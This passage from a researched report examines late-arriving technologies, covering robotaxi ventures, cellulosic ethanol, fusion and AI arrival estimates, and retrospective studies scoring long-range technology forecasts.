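Ford and Volkswagen, by then equal partners in Argo, closed it in October 2022. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said on the company's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022) that the industry had put more than $100 billion into Level 4 and nobody had found a profitable way to run it at scale. He no longer expected a "sudden aha moment". Ford moved several hundred of Argo's engineers to Level 3 systems for ordinary cars, which it thought it could sell much sooner.

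In 2022, Ford reduced the value of Argo in its accounts by $2.7 billion, and WXYZ reports that it also wrote off about $500 million in cash. The $2.7 billion overstates what Ford had spent, because much of it reversed a paper gain of about $3.5 billion that Ford had recorded in 2020, when Volkswagen's investment raised Argo's valuation. Volkswagen had contributed $1 billion in cash and a European self-driving unit valued at $1.6 billion, and had paid Ford $500 million for some of its Argo shares, according to BusinessLIVE (2022). Volkswagen Group took a charge of €1.9 billion. Volkswagen probably lost more real money than Ford because it invested later, at the higher price.

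GM kept funding Cruise, its self-driving taxi company, for two more years. Cruise carried paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver from 2022, so GM had a working product about three years after the date it had forecast. But in October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about twenty feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business (GM, 2024).

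GM had invested more than $10 billion in its robotaxi business, Cruise, since 2016, according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). In the last three years, Cruise lost $6.3 billion before restructuring charges, on revenue of $461 million. GM reclassified most of that revenue as interest and other non-operating income, which means it did not come from fares. GM wrote off another $1.1 billion in 2024, partly for a vehicle without a steering wheel that it had designed for the service.

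Most American driverless taxis today belong to Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and is now owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, close to the dates the carmakers had given. It did not serve the general public in both San Francisco and Los Angeles until late 2024, about five years after GM had expected to be in several dense cities.

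Waymo has since grown quickly. It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even 20,000 cars is not high volume for a carmaker, since Ford alone sells about two million vehicles a year in the United States. Driverless taxis are established in some cities, but Ford's forecast has not come true at the scale it described.

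Waymo's expansion may also be running late. In February 2026, Waymo planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year. At the end of October, it was operating in 15 cities in total (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Investors set that $126 billion valuation in February, fourteen months after GM gave up. Waymo has not yet shown that it can make money, so Farley's complaint about the lack of a profitable business still applies. The valuation therefore does not show that GM quit just before the technology paid off. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Even if Waymo earned all of that revenue, investors valued it at about 85 times its annual sales at that rate. Its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California.

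Alphabet could afford to wait longer than GM. The division's quarterly loss was about 5% of Alphabet's operating income of $40.6 billion, while Cruise's 2023 loss equaled 22% of the adjusted profit of GM's North American business. Nuclear utilities could pass some of the cost of their delays on to customers, but a carmaker has to cover the cost of late robotaxis from its profit on trucks. Alphabet's willingness to fund Waymo may also have limits, since Waymo took out its first loan, of $5 billion, in October.

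### Cellulosic ethanol

American ethanol plants mostly ferment sugar from corn starch. Corn stalks, straw and wood also contain sugar, but in the form of cellulose, a tough material that yeast cannot digest. An ethanol plant has to break up the material with heat, steam or acid, then add enzymes that release the sugar. These sources were attractive because farmers throw much of this material away and nobody eats it.

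In January 2006, President George W. Bush set a goal of making this kind of ethanol "practical and competitive within six years", or by 2012. Congress wrote a similar expectation into law in December 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* describes the new schedule, which required 36 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2022, including 16 billion made from cellulose. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could reduce the requirement if companies couldn't produce enough. The table compares the law's targets with the volumes the EPA eventually required.

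| Year | Target in the 2007 law | Final requirement | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 billion gallons | 0.51 billion | 4.9% |
| 2021 | 13.5 billion gallons | 0.56 billion | 4.1% |
| 2022 | 16 billion gallons | 0.63 billion | 3.9% |

These figures make cellulosic ethanol production look larger than it was. In 2014 the EPA decided that gas from rotting landfill waste counted as cellulosic fuel, and this gas soon made up nearly all of the total. Companies made only about ten million gallons of cellulosic ethanol in a good year, less than a thousandth of the 2022 target. The category has kept growing, and AgriNews (2023) lists a requirement of 1.38 billion gallons for 2025, but most of the benefit has gone to people who collect gas from landfills and farms.

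Federal law called for 100 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel in 2010 and 250 million in 2011, but companies registered none in either year. For 2012, EPA cut the target from 500 million gallons to about 9 million, and companies registered about 20,000. The oil industry sued because refiners had to buy credits for fuel that didn't exist. In January 2013, a federal court ruled that EPA had to predict production neutrally and could not choose a high number to encourage producers.

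In February 2007 the Department of Energy also offered up to $385 million to six companies, expecting their plants to make more than 130 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol a year. These companies are a useful group to follow because the department picked them before anyone knew the results. Only three of the six built a full-sized plant, and by 2021 none of the three was making cellulosic ethanol commercially.

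One of them, Range Fuels, built a plant in Georgia with help from a federal grant of up to $76 million and a federally guaranteed loan of $80 million. The plant closed in 2011 having sold little or no ethanol, and another company bought the site for $5.1 million. The other two opened their plants in 2014, and the chemical company DuPont, which was not among the six, opened a third plant in 2015.

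| Plant | Approximate cost | Intended output a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET-DSM, Iowa | $275 million | 20 million gallons | Stopped commercial production by 2020 |
| Abengoa, Kansas | $500 million | 25 million gallons | Sold for $48.5 million in 2016, after bankruptcy |
| DuPont, Iowa | $225 million | 30 million gallons | Closed in 2017 |

Baled corn stalks arrived full of dirt and stones, which wore out the machinery, and oil prices halved in 2014, just as the plants were opening. Producers also blamed the EPA, which set its requirements for 2014 and 2015 late, leaving investors unsure whether anyone would have to buy the fuel. The delay probably did discourage new plants, but the three plants together would have made 75 million gallons a year at full output, about half of one percent of the 2022 target. Meeting the target would have taken more than 600 plants of the same average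 size.

The German company Verbio bought DuPont's cellulosic ethanol plant in 2018 and now uses it to make gas from corn stalks, so this plant, like the reprocessing plants built for breeder reactors, was put to another use. The Brazilian company Raízen has continued to make ethanol from sugarcane waste, using technology developed with a Canadian firm, which shows that the process works. But the companies that built American plants to meet the 2007 schedule mostly lost their money.

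### Studies of many investments

These three cases are well known partly because they went badly. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch addressed this selection bias by taking 88 major innovations from the past 150 years and comparing those that produced a boom and crash in share prices with those that did not. Radio and aviation produced bubbles in the 1920s, for example, but the laser never did.

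Goldfarb and Kirsch found that four things made a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knew which uses of the technology would make money, or when.
- The public could buy shares in companies that did little else.
- Many inexperienced investors were in the market.
- The technology made a good story.

The second condition explains why the Picturephone caused no bubble. It was a small part of a huge telephone company, so someone excited by video calls couldn't invest in that technology alone. Investors excited by driverless cars could buy shares in companies such as Luminar, which made laser sensors for the cars. Luminar went public in December 2020, was soon worth more than $10 billion, and filed for bankruptcy five years later.

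A bubble can form around a technology that has already arrived. Investors in radio lost fortunes after 1929, although millions of families owned a set by then. The sample also consists of innovations that turned out to be important, so it probably includes few that never arrived. It is good evidence about when investors get carried away, but it can't be used to estimate how often they lose money because a technology missed its expected date.

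*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2016), by Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and Francis O'Sullivan, gives a partial measure of what happened to investments that depended on a technology arriving on time. It compares the risk and return of hundreds of venture capital investments in clean energy companies with those of investments in software and medical technology. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit. They put more than $25 billion into clean energy from 2006 to 2011 and got back less than half. Companies developing new materials, chemical processes or hardware used the most money and had the worst returns.

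Part of the problem was that venture funds usually last about ten years and their managers prefer to sell companies within five, but a new kind of battery or fuel can take longer than that to leave the laboratory. It then needs a factory costing hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone knows whether it will make a profit. New drugs also take a long time to develop, but large drug companies often buy start-ups years before their products are ready, so early investors don't have to wait. Few energy companies were willing to buy start-ups that early.

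The study appeared only five years after the last of these investments, so its loss figures may be too high. Some slow companies may have done better later, although a venture fund that had to close before then would not have benefited.

Clean energy also shows that a technology can arrive on time and still ruin its investors. The solar company Solyndra designed panels that used no crystalline silicon, which was very expensive in 2008. Then the price of silicon fell by about 90%, ordinary panels became cheap, and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, owing the US government more than $500 million. Solyndra was in much the same position as the Lisp machine makers, whose product was worth buying only while ordinary computers stayed slow. Forecasters who expected cheap solar power were right, but Chinese manufacturers supplied most of the panels.

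### What the accounts leave out

A company's accounts record what it spent and earned, but other people may get most of the benefit of its work. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. This figure is an average for the whole economy, and a failed project may create no value, but the estimate suggests that investors' losses are a poor measure of whether the public was better off.

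The Picturephone is a reasonable example. In 1969 Willard Boyle and George Smith of Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, invented the charge-coupled device, a chip that turns light into an electrical signal. Smith's department was also developing the Picturephone's camera tube. The chip later made digital cameras possible and won its inventors a Nobel Prize. A calculation of what AT&T lost on video calls leaves out the chip's value. NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure* quotes the historian Kenneth Lipartito's argument that when a bold project fails, "others continue along the same road".

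Overbuilding can help later companies too. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt. The companies that bought their cables cheaply could carry video at low prices a few years later.

The accounts also leave out the slower investments that people never made because they expected the new technology to replace them. Nathan Rosenberg (1976) argued in *On Technological Expectations* that firms may sensibly put off buying a good machine if they think a better one is coming. But documented examples of serious harm are scarce, because a railway that nobody proposed leaves no records. Even when somebody did reject a plan, there were usually other reasons.

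In May 2018, Nashville voters rejected a $5.4 billion plan for light rail and buses. Some opponents had argued that driverless cars would soon make trains obsolete. Waymo had no public service in Nashville for years afterwards, and voters approved a different, mostly bus-based plan in 2024. The forecast may have contributed to the six-year delay, but nobody knows how many votes it changed. The 2018 plan also needed a large tax increase, and the mayor who championed it had resigned two months before the vote.

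Medical training provides slightly better evidence. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. Training a radiologist takes about a decade, so a mistaken halt would be slow to correct. Bo Gong and colleagues (2019) surveyed Canadian medical students and found that about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice would not consider it because of AI. The survey measured intentions and had only 322 respondents. US hospitals kept filling nearly all their radiology training places, and ten years after Hinton's advice they still struggle to find enough radiologists.

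## Expert estimates of the arrival date, collected over time

An old joke about fusion is that it is always thirty years away. If that were true, experts would have pushed the expected date back by a year every year, and an investor who noticed would know not to rely on the latest date. Checking this requires estimates from many different years, which researchers have collected for fusion and for human-level AI.

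### How an expected date can move

Suppose that experts in 2000 expected a technology in 2030, a wait of 30 years, and that someone asks them again in 2010.

| Answer in 2010 | Wait in 2010 | What happened to the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 30 years | Receded by a year every year |
| 2035 | 25 years | Receded by half a year every year |
| 2030 | 20 years | Stood still |
| 2025 | 15 years | Moved closer, so the wait shrank faster than the calendar |

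A predicted arrival date stays the same only if the estimated wait shrinks by one year every year. Suppose experts predict 2030, then ten years later predict 2035. The date has slipped by five years, though the new estimate sounds like progress because the wait is five years shorter.

A receding date doesn't always mean that experts have failed to learn. Suppose a technology depends on a lucky discovery and, in any year before it arrives, has a 2.3% chance of arriving. The chance that it is still missing after 30 years is 0.977³⁰, or about 50%, so a perfectly informed expert would say that it is as likely as not to arrive within 30 years. If it had not arrived a decade later, the same expert would give the same 30-year estimate and still be correct. A receding date is more embarrassing for people who published a schedule of steps, as the fusion planners did in 1976, because it means the steps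 took longer than they expected.

### Fusion estimates since the 1980s

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) compiles estimates of fusion's arrival from 45 texts published between 1985 and 2022. It separates estimates for a demonstration plant, the first to send electricity to the grid, from those for a commercial one. After fitting curves to the estimates, it concludes that the joke that fusion never gets any closer is wrong. By its estimate, fusion was 19.3 years away three decades before the study, 28.3 years away two decades before, 27.8 years away one decade before, and 17.8 years away at the time of the study.

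These four numbers are points on the fitted curve for a demonstration plant, not averages of the estimates made in those years. Adding each number to its year gives the expected date.

| Year | Years away | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

On these figures, the expected date of a fusion plant receded by 19 years between 1992 and 2002, which is worse than the joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away. It receded by almost ten years over the next decade, matching the joke, and did not change between 2012 and 2022. Takeda and colleagues describe this as accelerating progress, although the date never moved earlier. Still, a decade without further delay was a real improvement on the previous two.

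The figure for 1992 is very uncertain because only two of the texts about a demonstration plant appeared before 2004. One, from 1989, put such a plant 10 or 20 years away, and the other, from 2000, put it at least 25 years away.

A bigger problem is that about 13 of the 45 texts only quote the joke, which is a complaint about forecasts rather than a forecast. If an author wrote that fusion "has always been 50 years away", Takeda and colleagues recorded an estimate of 50 years. They did this even for a book that mentioned the idea only to dispel it. They argue that writers who repeat a number probably share the mood behind it. They may be partly right, since the number in the joke has fallen over time. The texts mostly put it at 50 years between 1996 and 2011, at 40 in 2014 and 2015, and at 30 from 2018.

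Some of the other entries are doubtful too. One is a date for the first sustained fusion reaction, a laboratory result, but it is listed with the dates for power plants. A remark in Stephen Dean's history of the US programme seems to appear twice, once as 50 years and once as 70. Several entries are only minimums, because their authors wrote "at least". Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not systematic.

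They also fitted straight lines to test whether the wait shrank over the whole period. According to their table of results, it shrank by 0.25 years a year for a demonstration plant and by 0.43 for a commercial one, though one sentence in the article swaps the two slopes. Neither trend is statistically significant. If the wait had not changed, random scatter would still produce slopes this steep about 21% and 17% of the time, respectively, so the fitted lines can't rule out a constant wait.

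Even if both slopes are real, the expected date receded by about 7.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by nearly 6 years per decade for a commercial one. The estimates for a demonstration plant agree closely enough to rule out an expected date that stayed the same throughout.

Eleven of the 26 estimates for a commercial plant are jokes, but removing them doesn't change the result much. In the other fifteen, the estimated wait shrinks by about 0.6 years a year, but they are so scattered that this could easily be chance.

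The curves fit better than the straight lines and are statistically significant. They show the expected wait peaking in 2001 for commercial plants, at 53 years, and in 2006 for a demonstration plant, at 29 years. Official American estimates of the wait also lengthened, from 22 years in the reference path of the 1976 plan to 35 years in the advisory panel's 1990 proposal. So the rise in pessimism is probably real. The later decline in pessimism is harder to interpret because the people supplying the dates also changed. Three of the eight texts from 2021 and 2022 report the expectations of private fusion companies, which were raising money.

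### The early record for AI

Donald Michie ran the first known survey of AI researchers in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, and 63 apparently answered. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later.

Those who said 20 years or less were wrong by 1992. The 50-year limit passed in 2022, so the middle group has been wrong for only four years, and the most pessimistic group may still be right. This record is much better than the famous quotations from the 1960s suggest. However, Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident anyone was. Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey until 2005, so nobody can tell from surveys whether the expected date moved later between 1972 and 2005.

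Researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them with dates. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed them. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the middle of any range, so I. J. Good's "1994, give or take ten years" would become 1994. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. If the prediction was for only partial AI, or for AI far beyond human ability, he left the date unadjusted.

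About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, but the rest varied so widely that gaps of fifty years were common. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but won't arrive during their career.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in the hope that it will save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory looks wrong.

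Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like those of laypeople. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this result rests on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. They had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether the person was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Good and several others therefore counted as experts for some of their predictions and as laypeople for others. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was in the expert group. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

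| Group | Put AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

In predictions made since 2000, the median arrival date for general AI was 2033 among researchers working on it and 2051 among other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. People who think general AI is close have more reason to work on it, so a poll of these specialists would probably give early dates whether or not they were right.

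The collection also draws heavily on a few groups of people. AI Impacts' cleaned version, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, keeps only 65 of the 95 predictions, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, futurists who mostly knew each other from 1990s mailing lists made 18, and people interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012 made 23. The institute that paid for the search also ran the website that published most of those interviews, and one of its founders was among the futurists. A search by people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

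Muehlhauser (2016) judged by eye, from a chart of these predictions and the early surveys, that the median predicted date had moved later by about a year every year. He suspects that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because less than ten seems too soon without a clear path and more than fifty sounds overconfident unless there is a specific obstacle. His explanation is plausible, but the collection has only three forecasts from the two decades after 1970 and a large cluster from 2011 and 2012, so it can't really show a steady trend.

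### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Later surveys are better evidence because they put the same question to many people at once. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups, including the most cited living AI scientists, for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing most human jobs as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, posted in 2025, gives a median answer of 2040 and an average of 2081. The average is later because answers could be as late as the year 5000 but no earlier than 2012.

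*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the only large surveys that repeat a question in nearly the same words. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences, and they numbered 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The table gives the years by which they put the chance at 50%.

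| Survey | Every task | Wait | Every occupation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

The forecast date for tasks barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years closer in just over a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which is probably a large part of the reason. The larger sample doesn't explain the change, since researchers from the newly added conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's.

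For occupations, the forecast date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier. The questions about tasks and occupations are almost the same, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Answers about 70 years apart therefore suggest that many respondents had no settled view. The form of the question also affected the answers. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Planning around any one of these dates would be unwise, and the shift between surveys with the same wording is more informative.

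The researchers also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) compared the answers from 2016 and 2022 and found that the median milestone had slipped by three years in the six years between surveys. A date could slip even when the technology was close. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023. In 2022 they expected it in 2025, but AI managed it in 2023.

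Experts should bring their dates forward when a technology is about to arrive, but they may also do so during a wave of enthusiasm, which makes the change hard to interpret. Muehlhauser suggested collecting old forecasts for technologies that did arrive, such as space flight and intercontinental missiles. Comparing those with the fusion estimates would show whether experts usually bring their dates forward before a technology arrives, and how often they do so before a disappointment.

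*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest large panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected it in 2050 if it happened at all. After accounting for the other 20%, the chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2057.

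That is later than the 2023 survey's estimate of 2047, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work. But the panel contains different people, including economists and policy researchers, and its members may take a while to agree that AGI exists. The comparison therefore doesn't show that experts' estimates have started moving later again. When the institute repeated an earlier question about how much AI will affect society by 2040, experts predicted a slightly larger effect than they had nine months before.

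Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions, seem to have changed their minds more. In a 2022 tournament they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In 2026 they gave it an 80% chance by 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it came. The 2022 definition was stricter, requiring AI to replace human labour fully or transform the world to a similar degree, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five kinds of expert it reviewed had moved their estimated dates earlier in recent years.

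AI has still progressed faster than some of the new estimates implied. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in 2025 the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. That is about 6% a year at a steady rate, but Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. In spring 2026 the experts also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, and testers measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

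Estimates depend at least as much on who is asked as on the year they are asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many apparently close to the AI safety community. Half the group expected human-level AI by 2030, twenty years earlier than the institute's median expert, and Lifland and colleagues expected it even sooner.

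## Large sets of forecasts scored afterwards

Several researchers have taken every usable technology forecast from an older book, report or survey and checked what happened. Because they didn't pick out forecasts already known to have failed, their results can show how often forecast technologies arrive late.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted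 as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred passed.

Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite television and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

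Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting cheaper and more powerful for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Extending trends worked badly in other fields. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) points out that anyone who projected the past pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Kay adds that automated grocery stores had become feasible by 1998 but shoppers didn't want them.

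Some of the failed forecasts came true late. One of the hundred innovations was an effective way to control appetite and weight, and drugs that do this well reached large numbers of people in the early 2020s, about twenty years after the due date. Another was human hibernation lasting months, which doctors still can't induce.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Their wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser found a good reason to think they expected 90 or more of the innovations to arrive. They gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, to innovations on a second list of "less likely" ones in the same book, so they must have thought those on the main list were likelier than that.

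### Scoring the date as well as the event

Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had arrived by 2000, so one that arrived in 1970 counted as a success. Researchers at Bryce Space and Technology, an American consulting firm, used a rule that also penalised overly cautious forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, in either direction. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1994 and 2006.

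This rule allows short delays. In 1972, forecasters expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level around 2005, within the allowance of 8.4 years.

The firm first applied the rule to about 300 technology forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but the data were not sufficient to determine why.

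Open Philanthropy, the funder where Muehlhauser worked, then paid the firm to study long-range forecasts in several fields. Mullins (*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018) collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 books and reports published between 1964 and 2000, and managed to check 435 of them. About 35% of those succeeded. Technology forecasts did slightly better, with 47 successes out of 128, and economic forecasts did worst, with 17 out of 91.

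Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues conclude the same about theirs. However, Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened, so the comparison leaves out any forecast still unfulfilled.

Mullins's counts for each forecasting method allow a fairer summary. The table leaves out a dozen forecasts that were wrong by more than 23 years, most of them because the event came early.

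| How the forecasters worked | Happened near the date | Happened much too early or late | Had not happened when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended a numerical trend | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Described a trend in words | 42% | 28% | 31% |
| Used a mathematical model | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Wrote scenarios | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Asked experts | 17% | 16% | 67% |
| All methods | 36% | 20% | 44% |

If the events in the middle column split evenly between early and late, about 10% of the forecasts were too pessimistic and about 54% too optimistic. Most of the overly optimistic forecasts had still not come true when the researchers checked, although many had been due by 2000. The last column may be slightly too high, because the researchers did not look for a later date for forecasts that something would stay the same.

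Almost all the forecasts in the "asked experts" row come from the 1964 RAND study, whose panel expected a lunar base before 2000. RAND used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The panel also expected machine translation in the 1970s and fusion power in the mid-1980s. Of the 61 RAND forecasts that Mullins checked, 11 succeeded.

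The experts' predictions that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted, on average. RAND's panel therefore seems to have been too cautious about some technologies and much too hopeful about most. But some of the predictions counted as early were probably misread. For example, the panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, and the closest match Mullins could find was the bazooka, which the army already had in 1942.

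Mullins's figures don't support the conclusion that every forecasting method beat guesswork. The experts succeeded 17% of the time, while Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. There were so few forecasts that the difference could be due to chance. Muehlhauser also didn't find the 21% estimate convincing, because it assumes that an event is equally likely in any year of a 59-year period.

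The success rate did not fall for longer-range forecasts. It was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead and 36% for those more than twenty years ahead. But the scoring rule allows a ten-year forecast to be wrong by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so a longer-range forecast could miss by more years and still count as a success.

Japan's government has run some of the largest Delphi surveys, about every five years since 1971. Its later reviews found that, after twenty years or more, roughly two-thirds of the developments in the first survey had come true at least partly, but fewer than a third had done so completely. The survey can therefore be judged mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on whether partly fulfilled forecasts count as correct.

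### Why military forecasts scored so well

Kott and Perconti (2018), two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the most favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged how true each forecast was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76.

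| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information gathering | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in view | 0.50 |

The score is much higher than Fye and colleagues' 14%, mainly because the test was easier. A technology counted as available if anyone in a developed country had a tested prototype, offered it for sale or was trying it out. It counted even if armies were not using it widely or it had arrived many years early. This standard is close to the second of the four levels of arrival, a first working product.

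The list also includes some opposing forecasts. One source predicted lasers on aircraft that could destroy other aircraft, and another predicted no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. Opposing forecasts like these can't all be wrong, so including both sides raises the lowest possible score. However, Kott and Perconti also turned hedged statements such as "it is possible" into firm predictions, which tended to lower the scores of careful forecasters.

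The gap between types of technology is harder to dismiss, because the same judges used the same scale throughout. Forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those about physical equipment averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made thirty years earlier. Kott and Perconti still defend their overall figure, and in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) they recommend such forecasts to NATO as a guide for its research spending.

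### Why the scores are hard to interpret

In his 2019 essay on long-range forecasting, Muehlhauser concluded that he had learned little from these studies, including the one he had commissioned from Mullins.

His first complaint is vague wording. One forecaster predicted in 1987 that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990, which anyone with the right statistics can check. But in 1964 the RAND panel expected automation to progress by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines." Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by 2000 but could only play chess, so the forecast could be judged right or wrong by decades, depending on how strict the judge was.

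Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Mullins treated any event described as "likely" as a firm prediction. Someone who makes a hundred forecasts at 65% confidence and gets 35 wrong has judged the odds correctly, but a study like this would record a 35% failure rate.

Accuracy also depends on how hard the forecasts were. In a study that Kott and Perconti cite, a panel in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Tossing a coin for each would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about 5% of the time, so the panel probably knew something, but much less than 72% suggests. For most forecasts, nobody can calculate the success rate expected from guessing. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their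 predictions.

These problems make it unwise to trust any single percentage. They have less effect on comparisons within a study, such as the one between computing and other fields, unless forecasters in one field chose easier questions.

### Are futurists "fine" or hopeless?

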